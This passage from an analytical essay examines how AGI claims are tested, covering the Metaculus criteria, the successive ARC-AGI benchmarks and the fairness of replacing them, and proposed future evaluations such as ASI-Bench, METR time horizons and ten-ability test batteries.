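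Governments don't provide this check either. The US review of new models is voluntary and doesn't clear them for release, and Europe has no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

### Metaculus' conditions for AGI

The forecasting website Metaculus has to define AGI in advance, because it scores people on whether their predictions come true. It asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and when the first general one will. Each question has four conditions, and a single system has to meet all of them.

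| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on questions like those in the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on average |
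| Technical problems | Match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions |

An earlier version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain how it solved an exam problem or report its progress during a game. This prevents a developer from qualifying with four specialised programs joined together.

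Forecasters have tended to expect the weaker milestone in the late 2020s and the stronger one in the early 2030s, though the Metaculus medians shift. The weaker question may resolve sooner than these dates suggest. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the weaker question's four conditions as met. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd questions and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

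Mollick's count isn't a ruling by Metaculus, and it combines results from three models, although the question requires a single system. The AGI Society raises a similar issue about Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. But a more capable internal model produced the proof, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can do. A newer model could probably match all three results on Mollick's list, but someone would have to test it.

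Several of the conditions are also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who knows about language models can ask for something commercial models refuse to do. GPT-4.5 passed for human under different rules, so its result doesn't settle the matter.

The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. This rule is meant to prevent contamination, but only the developer could check it for a closed model trained on much of the internet.

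The Atari condition is the most like ARC-AGI-3, because it limits how much practice the system gets. It is easier in that *Montezuma's Revenge* is decades old and a model may have read guides to it. But the game keeps running while the player thinks, which makes it harder, so Astra's success at 55 turn-based games doesn't show that it would meet this condition.

Under the earlier version's rules, a public demonstration can settle a question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the conditions. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Brockman's statement wouldn't have been enough, because he gave his opinion about AGI and didn't claim that Astra met the four conditions.

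### Who decides, and who gains

| | Who decides | On what evidence | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's verification | The foundation's staff | One run per setting on hidden tasks | AI laboratories help fund the foundation |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's panel, until April 2026 | Independent experts, once OpenAI had declared AGI | Not announced | OpenAI could gain from a yes and Microsoft from a no |
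| Metaculus, weaker question | The site, or the author and two experts in a dispute | Four tests, or a credible statement by the developers | Forecasters gain or lose points, and developers gain publicity |

ARC Prize has the best evidence, but that evidence shows only how well a model did on ARC Prize's tasks. The panel would have answered the question people care about, whether a system is AGI, but the public might never have learned how it decided. Expert judgment would probably have worked better than a fixed list for weighing unexpected evidence, such as a system that makes scientific discoveries but can't play an old video game.

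Metaculus wrote its conditions before anyone knew which systems would meet them, so nobody can adjust the threshold to suit a particular model. But the conditions become outdated. The Winograd condition, for example, now does little to distinguish between leading models.

Metaculus is also less strict than ARC Prize about who supplies the evidence. If a company credibly stated that one of its models met all four conditions and nobody objected, Metaculus could settle the weaker question without an independent test. ARC Prize wouldn't accept a company's own figure as a verified score, even for one run.

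## Why write a new test each time one is solved, and is that fair?

Metaculus keeps its conditions for AGI even after some of them have become too easy for models. ARC Prize instead replaces its tests, and each has lasted much less time than the one before.

| Test | Released | High score that ended its run | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, o3 preview, December 2024 | 5 years |
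| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

People who think Astra is AGI see writing another test as changing the standard after it has been met. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, intenex argued that Astra was effectively AGI because it had passed "the most famous benchmark designed specifically to measure AGI progress", which the benchmark's makers had repeatedly made harder.

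However, ARC Prize's designers started on each new test before models had solved the previous one, partly because they had found faults in the older tests. They began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when the best contest entry had solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They opened a preview of ARC-AGI-3 to competitors in July 2025, when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had been 3% just two months earlier.

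### What was wrong with ARC-AGI-1

The most serious fault was that brute force worked too well. In the 2020 contest, which drew 913 teams, the winning program solved 20% of the private puzzles. But *ARC-AGI-2* reports a later analysis which found that at least one team had solved each of 49% of the puzzles. Most of the successful programs searched through combinations of ready-made operations, so nearly half of the puzzles may have been solvable with very little reasoning.

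The pooled figure of 49% overstates what any one of the programs could do. Among hundreds of programs with different operations, a few will solve a given puzzle because one operation happens to suit it. But the designers were right to worry about it, since someone with enough computing power could put all those operations into one program.

The test also lacked a proper human baseline. Only two people had taken the private set. Outside researchers had tested online workers on the public puzzles, but differences in pay, time limits and software make such results hard to compare. In December 2024, the o3 preview passed a human baseline that Chollet and his colleagues called only "nominal".

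Those two people scored 97% and 98%, which points to another problem. If able people get nearly everything right without much effort, the test can't distinguish them from exceptional people, or a machine that matches the first group from one that matches the second.

Finally, all four major contests had used the same 100 private puzzles, and contestants had received roughly 10,000 scores on them. A single score reveals almost nothing about the puzzles, but with thousands of scores, contestants could gradually fit their programs to them.

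Despite these faults, ARC-AGI-1 measured an ability that other progress in AI was not providing. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up basic language models by a factor of more than 10,000, while the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed at around 34%. ARC Prize therefore had good reason to keep the test for as long as it did.

### What ARC-AGI-2 repaired

For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at candidate grids and succeeded in 62% of them. On the puzzles in the final test, the success rate was 66%. The designers then divided the puzzles into public, semi-private and private sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets.

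The test's designers combined several rules in one puzzle to make brute-force search harder. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed area, resize some coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes to one side of the grid, and the colour of an outline determines which side. Some puzzles apply a rule repeatedly, with each object's position depending on the one before. A program that searches blindly can't confirm any step until it has the whole sequence right.

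*ARC-AGI-2* gives scores for several systems on both tests as of May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner, a brute-force search | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, 2024 prize winners | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, released version | 53.0% | 3.0% |

The search program's score fell by a factor of about 11, as the designers had hoped, but o3's fell by a factor of about 18. The new puzzles were harder for every kind of machine, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the drop came from closing the loophole and how much from making the test harder in general.

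They also can't show which of the three systems was best at the new puzzles. ARC Prize treats scores below 5% on this test as noise. A test that is too hard can fail to distinguish between systems, just as a saturated test can.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 became interactive

A grid puzzle, however complicated, gives the solver all the evidence and shows what kind of answer is required, so the solver never has to explore or choose a goal. Harder grids would not have tested either ability, so ARC Prize switched to games.

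The designers also suspected that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on puzzles similar to those in the test. This led them to undo a fix they had made in ARC-AGI-2, where they matched the public and hidden sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that matched sets also make it easier to train on lookalikes, so the designers deliberately made the new hidden games unlike the public ones. As a result, nobody can use a public score to predict a hidden one.

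Writing the tests now takes longer than solving them. ARC-AGI-2 took more than three years to develop and was solved in 16 months. ARC-AGI-3 was released at least eight months after its preview and was solved in less than six months.

### Measuring what is left

ARC Prize justifies replacing its tests by saying that the series measures a "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can't measure the size of the remaining gap or whether it is shrinking. Measuring that requires a new test of something models still can't do.

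*ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". The gap changes because AI improves. The foundation has kept the same definition of AGI between tests, though the phrase can sound like an admission that the goalposts move.

In the spring of 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation thought that most of the remaining gap between models and people concerned unfamiliar subjects. It argued that reasoning models can automate work if they know enough about the subject and something can check their answers exactly, as in much of programming. People depend less on either condition and can reason about a game they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3 was an attempt to measure that difference.

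The weakness of this approach is that the gap always looks enormous just after a new test comes out. The best score on the newest test was 3% in May 2025 and below 1% in March 2026. Models improved a great deal in those ten months, but someone who followed only the newest test would have thought they had got worse. A low score on a new ARC test partly measures how well its designers found a weakness in current models, so a score of 1% doesn't mean that AI is 1% of the way to AGI.

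The argument also gives no reason to stop. A foundation could keep measuring smaller and smaller gaps forever, so it needs a way to tell when the gap has closed.

### When Chollet would stop

In June 2024, before any program had come close to solving ARC-AGI-1, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet whether a model that scored 80% within a year would be AGI. Chollet said quite possibly, but he wanted a model whose developers had not tried to anticipate the hidden puzzles in its training. The website for the prize that he and Mike Knoop launched that month described a solution more modestly, as a stepping stone towards AGI and, at minimum, a new way to program computers by giving them examples.

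Six months later, the o3 preview scored 87.5%, and Chollet said it wasn't AGI. Critics have a point that he changed his standard. In June, he had been willing to take a high score as a sign of AGI, but by December he was asking what the model still couldn't do. In his defense, "quite possibly" was not a promise, and o3 had trained on some of the public ARC puzzles. But the rules allowed that training, and his main objection was that o3 still failed at easy tasks.

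He made this a general rule in his post on o3, writing that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

Writing a new test each time one is solved fits the foundation's definition of AGI better than relying on any single score. If a system could learn everything that people can learn, as efficiently as they do, nobody should be able to write a test that is easy for people but hard for the system. Solving one test isn't enough to show this, because the next designer may find another such task. Astra doesn't clearly meet this condition even on ARC-AGI-3. It solved everything with the Provider Adapter harness, but with the Standard harness it could only partly complete games that people can complete.

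### Oddities, selected failures and superhuman skills

The rule may be impossible to satisfy, because a determined critic can always find some odd failure. In 2024, language models often failed to count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, which a young child can do. The models processed text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so the failure reflected how they received text more than how well they reasoned. People have perceptual blind spots too. If one odd failure is enough to disqualify a machine, one that takes in the world differently from us might never count as AGI, no matter what else it could do.

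A more careful version of the rule could deal with this by requiring a whole family of tasks that people find easy, and by giving the system a little practice, as we would give a person. The failure would not matter if the model quickly learned to spell the word out and count. But if it kept failing after as much practice as most people need, that would be serious under ARC Prize's definition, which is about learning.

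Another complaint is that choosing tasks because models fail them exaggerates the gap between models and people. Suppose designers write 1,000 tasks that people find easy, and a model solves 900. If they publish only the other 100, the model scores 0% on a test that people pass. Suppose a second model also solves 900 of the original 1,000, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's. It will solve about 90 of the published tasks, so the score will rise from 0% to about 90%, although the second model is no better than the first.

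ARC Prize uses a less crude method, and the selection steps in its papers mostly check whether people can solve a task, whether it duplicates another, and, for the games, whether random play can beat it. But its designers follow the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI", so they look for kinds of task that expose a weakness in AI. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, a critic who posts as @scaling01 argued that its method was designed to produce low scores.

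Looking for weaknesses is the right way to apply the stopping rule. The rule is met only if no task of a certain kind exists, so it makes sense to look where such a task is most likely to be found. An engineer checking whether a bridge is safe inspects its weakest joints, but wouldn't report their condition as that of the whole bridge. Similarly, ARC Prize can use selected tasks to show that a gap exists, but its scores on them are a poor guide to the gap's size.

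The rule also ignores tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people. Astra solved 97.6% of a set of research-level mathematics problems, nearly all of which are too hard for almost everyone. Under Chollet's rule, this result counts for nothing, but failing to learn one easy game would count against Astra.

Chollet could answer that AGI is about breadth, and that being superhuman at one thing doesn't make up for being unable to learn another. Otherwise, a pocket calculator would count as partial progress toward AGI. I think this accurately describes what he means by AGI. But it makes the rule a very late warning, because a system would meet it only after losing its last weakness, and by then it might be far better than people at most other things. It could have replaced many workers, or become very dangerous in the hands of hackers, while designers were still finding puzzles that it failed.

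### How hard would someone have to look?

No search can prove that there are no tasks that people find easy and a model fails, but a search can show that such tasks are probably rare. If 1% of the tasks that a group of designers produced were of this kind, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 tries without finding one, we could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%. After 30, we could be equally confident only that it was below about 10%.

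This holds only for the kinds of task those designers think of. We would learn almost nothing from three hundred grid puzzles about whether the model could learn to run a kitchen or settle a quarrel by text message. The designers would need a wide range of backgrounds, including teaching, training apprentices, child psychology, and puzzle writing. They would also need enough access to the model to study its mistakes and design new tasks around them.

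The motives of the people looking for new tasks matter as well. If OpenAI announced that it could find no easy task that Astra failed, few people would be impressed, because OpenAI would want this to be true. The same announcement from ARC Prize would be more convincing, since the foundation's work depends on finding such tasks. It would be better still to pay outsiders for each task they found, after ordinary people had confirmed that it was easy.

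The searchers should first try the same methods on an older model. If they quickly found dozens of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed but none that its successor failed, the successor's greater ability would probably explain the difference. If they found none for either model, they were probably bad at finding such tasks. They should also agree in advance on how long to search, because someone who can keep extending the deadline will eventually find a task the model fails.

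Such a search could report how easy the easiest remaining task is, which would be more useful than a yes or no. The ARC tests are a rough example. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. They averaged 2.7 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in the designers' own data, though the later paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives about five minutes. For candidate ARC-AGI-3 games, a successful attempt took a median of 8.1 minutes, but each game has at least six levels, so this figure isn't strictly comparable. Still, if designers have to make tasks longer and more demanding for people to make them hard for AI, they are running out of easy ones, and the remaining gap between people and AI is narrowing.

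### Deep Blue and the Turing test

People have complained for decades that once machines can do something, it no longer counts as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this as a mock theorem that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Chess is the usual example. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov, he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue didn't win a full match against Kasparov until the following year.

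Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind, even though it looks like moving the goalposts. It took Deep Blue's success to reveal the flaw in chess as a test. Deep Blue could do little besides play chess, so playing at that level doesn't require broad intelligence.

The Turing test is a less clear case. In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran such a test on four systems. Each judge, either a student or a paid online participant, exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person.

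When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to act like a young person who knew internet culture, judges picked it as the human over the real person in 73% of its conversations. Without that instruction, they picked it in 36%. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, in 23%.

Judges who couldn't tell the program from a person would have chosen it about half the time. The judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they found it more convincing than the people, and it easily passed by Turing's standard. But the drop to 36% suggests that much of its success came from playing a part well, and ELIZA's 23% suggests that some judges were guessing or asked poor questions. Someone who now wants longer conversations and expert judges can point to real weaknesses in the five-minute version.

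The complaint about moving goalposts is fairer against people who accepted the Turing test for years because they assumed no machine would pass it. In the discussion intenex started, another commenter, pkulak, admitted choosing the test as a personal benchmark mostly for that reason. Having chosen it, pkulak thought it would be wrong to abandon it now and was prepared to accept the result. Others replied that Turing never meant it as a pass-or-fail test of intelligence.

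### Replacing a flawed test and raising the standard

A critic can fairly discard a result if the test was flawed and the critic can say how the system exploited the flaw. Raising the standard after a system has passed a sound test is also fair, as long as everyone still credits the pass. Officials raise the bar after a high jumper clears it, but the jump still counts. People rightly resent it when someone treats a fair pass as a failure because they dislike the conclusion.

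ARC Prize replaced ARC-AGI-1 mostly because the test was flawed. Its designers had set out to fix it three years before o3 did well on it, and they listed specific faults. ARC Prize then moved to ARC-AGI-3 partly in response to suspected training on lookalike tasks, but mainly to test abilities that no grid puzzle could.

Replacing ARC-AGI-3 will mainly raise the standard. The designers chose to give the games fixed rules and clear goals, so ARC Prize can't claim to have discovered those limits in September, and it doesn't try to. It accepts that Astra "clears this bar" and that a test of open-ended work would be a different test. Writing another benchmark is fair because ARC Prize said at launch that saturating this one would not prove AGI.

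The test's publicity was less careful, and Semafor reported in April that the test would warn when AGI arrived. ARC Prize could prevent such misunderstandings about its next test by stating at launch what it will conclude if a model passes, and how much more likely AGI would then seem.

### Chollet's revised forecast

Astra did change Chollet's mind about the speed of progress. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he predicted that a leading model would saturate it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. After Astra's launch, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated", according to a copy of his post in the same Hacker News discussion. He expected the speed to surprise many people, and the new models to challenge opinions people had formed by using older ones.

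This revises a forecast about a benchmark, not a date for AGI. One commenter doubted that it was much of a surprise, since a six-month error in a one-year forecast is ordinary. Chollet's forecast was also conditional. According to another commenter, z7, he had warned in February that scores would rise quickly if large laboratories targeted the benchmark as they had ARC-AGI-2. If OpenAI did that with Astra, the result is close to what he predicted, but if it didn't, the result is more surprising and better evidence that models are becoming more general.

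Chollet's tone had changed more than his forecast. On Patel's podcast in 2024, he called large language models a dead end on the way to AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Models built on that technology have since scored perfectly or nearly so on his newest test. He can still claim he was right about the models of the time, which answered without reasoning first, because such models were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

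## Which tests should come next?

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out small, predictable games without instructions. It leaves out at least seven things that people regularly do:

- Choosing a goal. Each game already has one.
- Coping with chance, and with surroundings that change on their own.
- Keeping what they have learned. A game requires memory for one session, but an employee uses in March what they learned in January.
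- Using language and understanding people. The games contain no words and nobody to teach, persuade or disappoint.
- Acting in the physical world.
- Working reliably for a long time. A successful human attempt at a game took about eight minutes.
- Having original ideas. Designers check that every game has a solution before a model plays it.

A model may be good at something the games don't test. For example, Astra clearly uses language well, but its ARC-AGI-3 score is not evidence of that. Someone claiming that Astra is AGI therefore needs other tests.

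### ARC-AGI-4 and original ideas

ARC Prize has said very little about its next benchmark. Case and Danger call it ARC-AGI-4 and describe its subject as open-ended innovation, but they note that it had no official release material when they wrote. In its post on Astra, ARC Prize doesn't use that name and says only that it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

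Innovation is hard to score because a program can't check whether an idea is both new and good as easily as it can count the moves in a game. One solution would be to set problems where anyone can measure an answer but nobody knows the best one, such as designing the lightest bridge that holds a given load. If a system beat every human design, that would be good evidence of originality, although the organisers would still have chosen the goal.

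Alternatively, judges could compare inventions by people and AI systems without knowing which were which. This would allow much more open-ended tasks, such as inventing a game that people enjoy. But it would be slow and expensive, and judges might prefer ideas that merely sound impressive.

Recursive self-improvement is easier to score. Testers could give a system a fixed amount of computing power, ask it to train a better model, and measure the new model on hidden tasks. However, most people can't train a better model, so the test wouldn't follow the principle that ARC tasks should be easy for humans. A system could fail it without lacking any ability that most people have.

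Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say that such strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI. The distinction is less sharp under ARC Prize's definition, because an AGI should be able to learn whatever people can, and some people learn to do AI research.

### Research with less and less guidance

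*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can do research without being told how. The benchmark contains 60 projects in 11 fields, including chemistry, medicine and robotics. The system gets a goal and some data, and must produce results that a scoring program can check.

The researchers give each project to the system at four levels of guidance. In one project, the system must predict how a physical quantity that varies over a surface will change. At the first level, it gets the governing equation and a procedure for solving it, so it mainly has to write the code. At the second, it gets only the type of equation and method to use. At the third, it gets the observations and has to find a suitable model itself. The fourth adds irrelevant information to test whether the system gets distracted.

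The table shows scores out of 100 for 18 combinations of a model and agent software:

| What the system gets besides the goal and data | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.91 | 72.29 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Type of method only | 29.10 | 49.57 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Nothing | 26.62 | 51.60 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Irrelevant information | 26.99 | 50.41 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The systems scored about 22 points lower on average without the detailed procedure, and only another 2.5 points lower when the name of the method was also removed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure, not choosing the method. But the models may often have been able to guess the method from the data, in which case removing its name would have made little difference.

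The results are hard to relate to human ability. More than 40 experts built the benchmark over 31,000 hours, but the main results compare AI systems only with one another. A good chemist might score badly on the astronomy projects, or even on the chemistry ones without instructions. So a score of 51.60 doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is halfway to matching a human researcher.

The projects also have reference solutions, so someone already knew how to get a good result. Because a system could score 100 without discovering anything new, the benchmark tests independence better than originality.

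In November, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced a score of 79.86 on the same 60 projects, well above the score of any language model in the paper. Its software used no language model while solving them. The company had written a program for each project in advance, and running all 60 on a laptop cost an estimated $0.20. The score was almost the same at every level of guidance because the programs never read the guidance.

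Chollet's complaint about chess applies here too, since the people who wrote the programs did the research. The figure is also weak evidence. Unizen AI ran the public scoring software on public versions of the projects, whose reference answers anyone can see. The benchmark's organisers haven't checked the result. The company declined to submit its outputs for the private versions, citing intellectual property.

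Even so, the objection is sound. If a collection of special-purpose programs can get a high score, the score alone can't show that a system can do research. This doesn't undermine the scores in the table, because those models had to work out each project during the test. But a future model could do well because its developers had prepared it for these 60 projects.

Keeping some versions private may not prevent this, because a program written for the public version could still work on a private one that differs only in its data. New projects would be a better defence. Zhou and colleagues invite scientists to contribute them, and it would help if the organisers kept some secret until a system had finished its run.

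### Doing a whole job

Two other tests come closer to ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

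This test sets a demanding human standard, because the agent has to match someone who does the job for a living. At release, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, but that was almost a year before Astra, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The test's design still provides good evidence about whether an agent meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. Its main gap is that it covers only remote work that can be delivered as files.

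Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on long professional tasks whose results can be verified. Claude Opus 5.5 leads a leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI with 38.2%, followed by Astra with 34.2%. Claude Opus 5 scored 32.2%. Astra is only two percentage points ahead of Opus 5 here, although it scored about twice as high on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness, so its much greater skill at unfamiliar games evidently didn't bring a similar advantage on professional tasks.

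The same site lists Opus 5 at 44.33% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long computer tasks, whereas OpenAI's launch table gave the same model 70.2%. The lower figure counts only tasks the model completed. OpenAI may have given partial credit or used different settings. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but the completion rate better shows whether a model can deliver the finished work an employer asks for.

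Small mistakes matter more as a job gets longer. If a system has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't correct its mistakes, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. It would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time to have a 90% chance. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them, so a good test of long jobs should give systems the chance to do the same.

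### Measuring longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. It times skilled people on tasks that range from seconds to many hours, mostly in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and plots how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which its success rate is 50%.

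A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it might finish them much faster. When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour.

The horizon has a big advantage over an ordinary score because it has no maximum, so in principle it could grow from hours to weeks and months. But METR can only locate it if it has enough tasks that are too long for the model. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate may never fall to 50% within the set. The estimate then depends on how the testers extend the curve beyond their data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change it a lot.

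That is why METR can no longer measure the best models well. It could add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Paying five specialists $100 an hour for a task that takes each of them 40 hours would cost $20,000, and METR would need many such tasks.

A long horizon doesn't show that a model is reliable, either. Suppose a model working on a task is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any moment. If it has a 50% chance of finishing a ten-hour task, it has a 99% chance of finishing a task that takes about nine minutes. Real mistakes don't follow such a simple pattern, but the example shows why an employer might not trust a model with a ten-hour horizon to work alone for a morning.

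### Collections of games that keep growing

Games could test more than ARC-AGI-3 does. Some of the best human games depend on chance, hidden information or other players, so players must judge risks, guess what others believe, and cooperate or bluff. A game can also change its rules halfway through. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes interactive tests as part of a shift from viewing intelligence as pattern matching to viewing it as adapting to open-ended environments.

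Some researchers have therefore proposed large collections of games that designers would keep adding to. Designers would compare each system with people who are also playing the games for the first time. No score would mark the collection as solved, since a system that had mastered this year's games would still have to learn next year's. Developers could still prepare their systems for games in general, but as the collection became more varied, that would come closer to preparing them for every kind of task.

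The cost of human testing wouldn't rule out such a collection. People who tested candidate games for ARC-AGI-3 received at least $56,000 in total in basic fees, or about $414 for each of the 135 games in the final benchmark. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, so finding out whether people can solve a game costs roughly as much as having one leading model play it. ARC Prize's designers found it harder to keep thinking of games that are really different.

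Even a very varied collection of games would mostly test activities with clear rules and results. It could cover chance, change and some social understanding, but not raising a child or deciding which research question is worth a decade of work. Scores would also be difficult to compare between years if new games were harder than old ones.

### A battery of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues instead test many abilities separately. They divide each of the ten abilities in their definition into narrower ones worth a few points each. For instance, long-term memory retrieval has six points for producing ideas and words fluently and four for not making things up. To test the latter, a tester might ask for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, where the correct answer is that he never fought one.

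The battery describes what a system should be able to do and gives examples, rather than fixing a set of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for particular questions. People grade the answers by hand and may disagree about the score, a drawback the researchers accept.

They tested two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
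|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, but none came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page for the battery still listed scores only for these two models in August 2026, two weeks before Astra's launch. Newer models would probably score higher, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

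The zero for long-term storage is the most important result for interpreting Astra's performance. To earn these points, a system has to keep new information and use it later. It might have to remember the plot of a film, or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues compare current models to people with amnesia who have to relearn the context in every conversation.

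Developers work around this by letting a model read very long texts, such as all the code for a program, each time it answers. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one ability hides a weakness in another. They argue that this one takes a lot of computing power and fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Astra's memory features under the Provider Adapter harness seem to be a workaround of this kind. They let the model keep track of one long game, which is more like a large working memory than learning something permanently. Forrester similarly says that what Astra learns "dies with the run", and adds that current models don't adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up shared context the way a colleague does.

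People also use workarounds to remember things, such as diaries and filing cabinets, so it would be fairer to test whether a system remembers than how it does so. Testers could teach a system the customs of an invented company over several days, give it unrelated work for three weeks, and then see whether it still followed them. It could store its notes however it liked, as long as the testers counted the computing it used. If it did as well as new employees, it would be hard to argue that it had amnesia.

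The battery covers physical action only indirectly. One visual task asks which way a zipper should move to close a suitcase, but the system doesn't have to move it. GPT-5 scored zero on the visual reasoning tests that include this task. The researchers left out motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its body, which is reasonable given their definition. Someone who thinks AGI should be able to do most paid work would also want tests with robots, or at least remote-controlled equipment.

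### Google DeepMind's comparison with ordinary people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a framework that also has ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as realising that an answer is only a guess. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response.

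DeepMind's list of ten abilities gives more weight to social understanding than the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, which spreads it over several abilities. The battery puts recognising emotions in faces under visual processing, for example, and working out what others believe under reasoning. A system could do badly at all the social tasks and lose only a few points. In DeepMind's framework, the same weakness would show up as a low result for one of the ten abilities.

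Researchers first give the AI system many tasks for each ability, using hidden questions to prevent contamination. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out where the system would rank among them on each ability.

DeepMind's human baseline is better than the one for ARC-AGI-3 because it would include people who fail a task, whereas ARC-AGI-3's median for a level includes only people who finished it. DeepMind's baseline would also distinguish a task that nearly everyone finds easy from one that only a few people can do.

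The framework still lacks most of its tests. Burnell and Kelly say the largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities, and planned to announce the winners on 1 June. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the paper behind the framework, illustrates its method with hypothetical systems instead of real scores. One is above the human median on all ten abilities, and another is in the 99th percentile on all ten.

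### Average or minimum?

Whoever uses such a battery has to decide how to combine ten results. Suppose two systems get these scores:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the abilities | 100% each | 80% each |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 80% |
| Average | 90% | 80% |
| Minimum | 0% | 80% |

With a pass mark of 85% on average, only System A passes, but with a minimum of 75% on every ability, only System B does. System A would be like a brilliant colleague who forgets everything overnight, and System B like a fairly good one who remembers. System B seems closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, so the minimum is the better pass mark here.

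Using the minimum also stops developers from covering up a weakness by improving a strength. If a model can't remember anything, better mathematics can raise its average score just as much as better memory can, but only better memory will raise its minimum.

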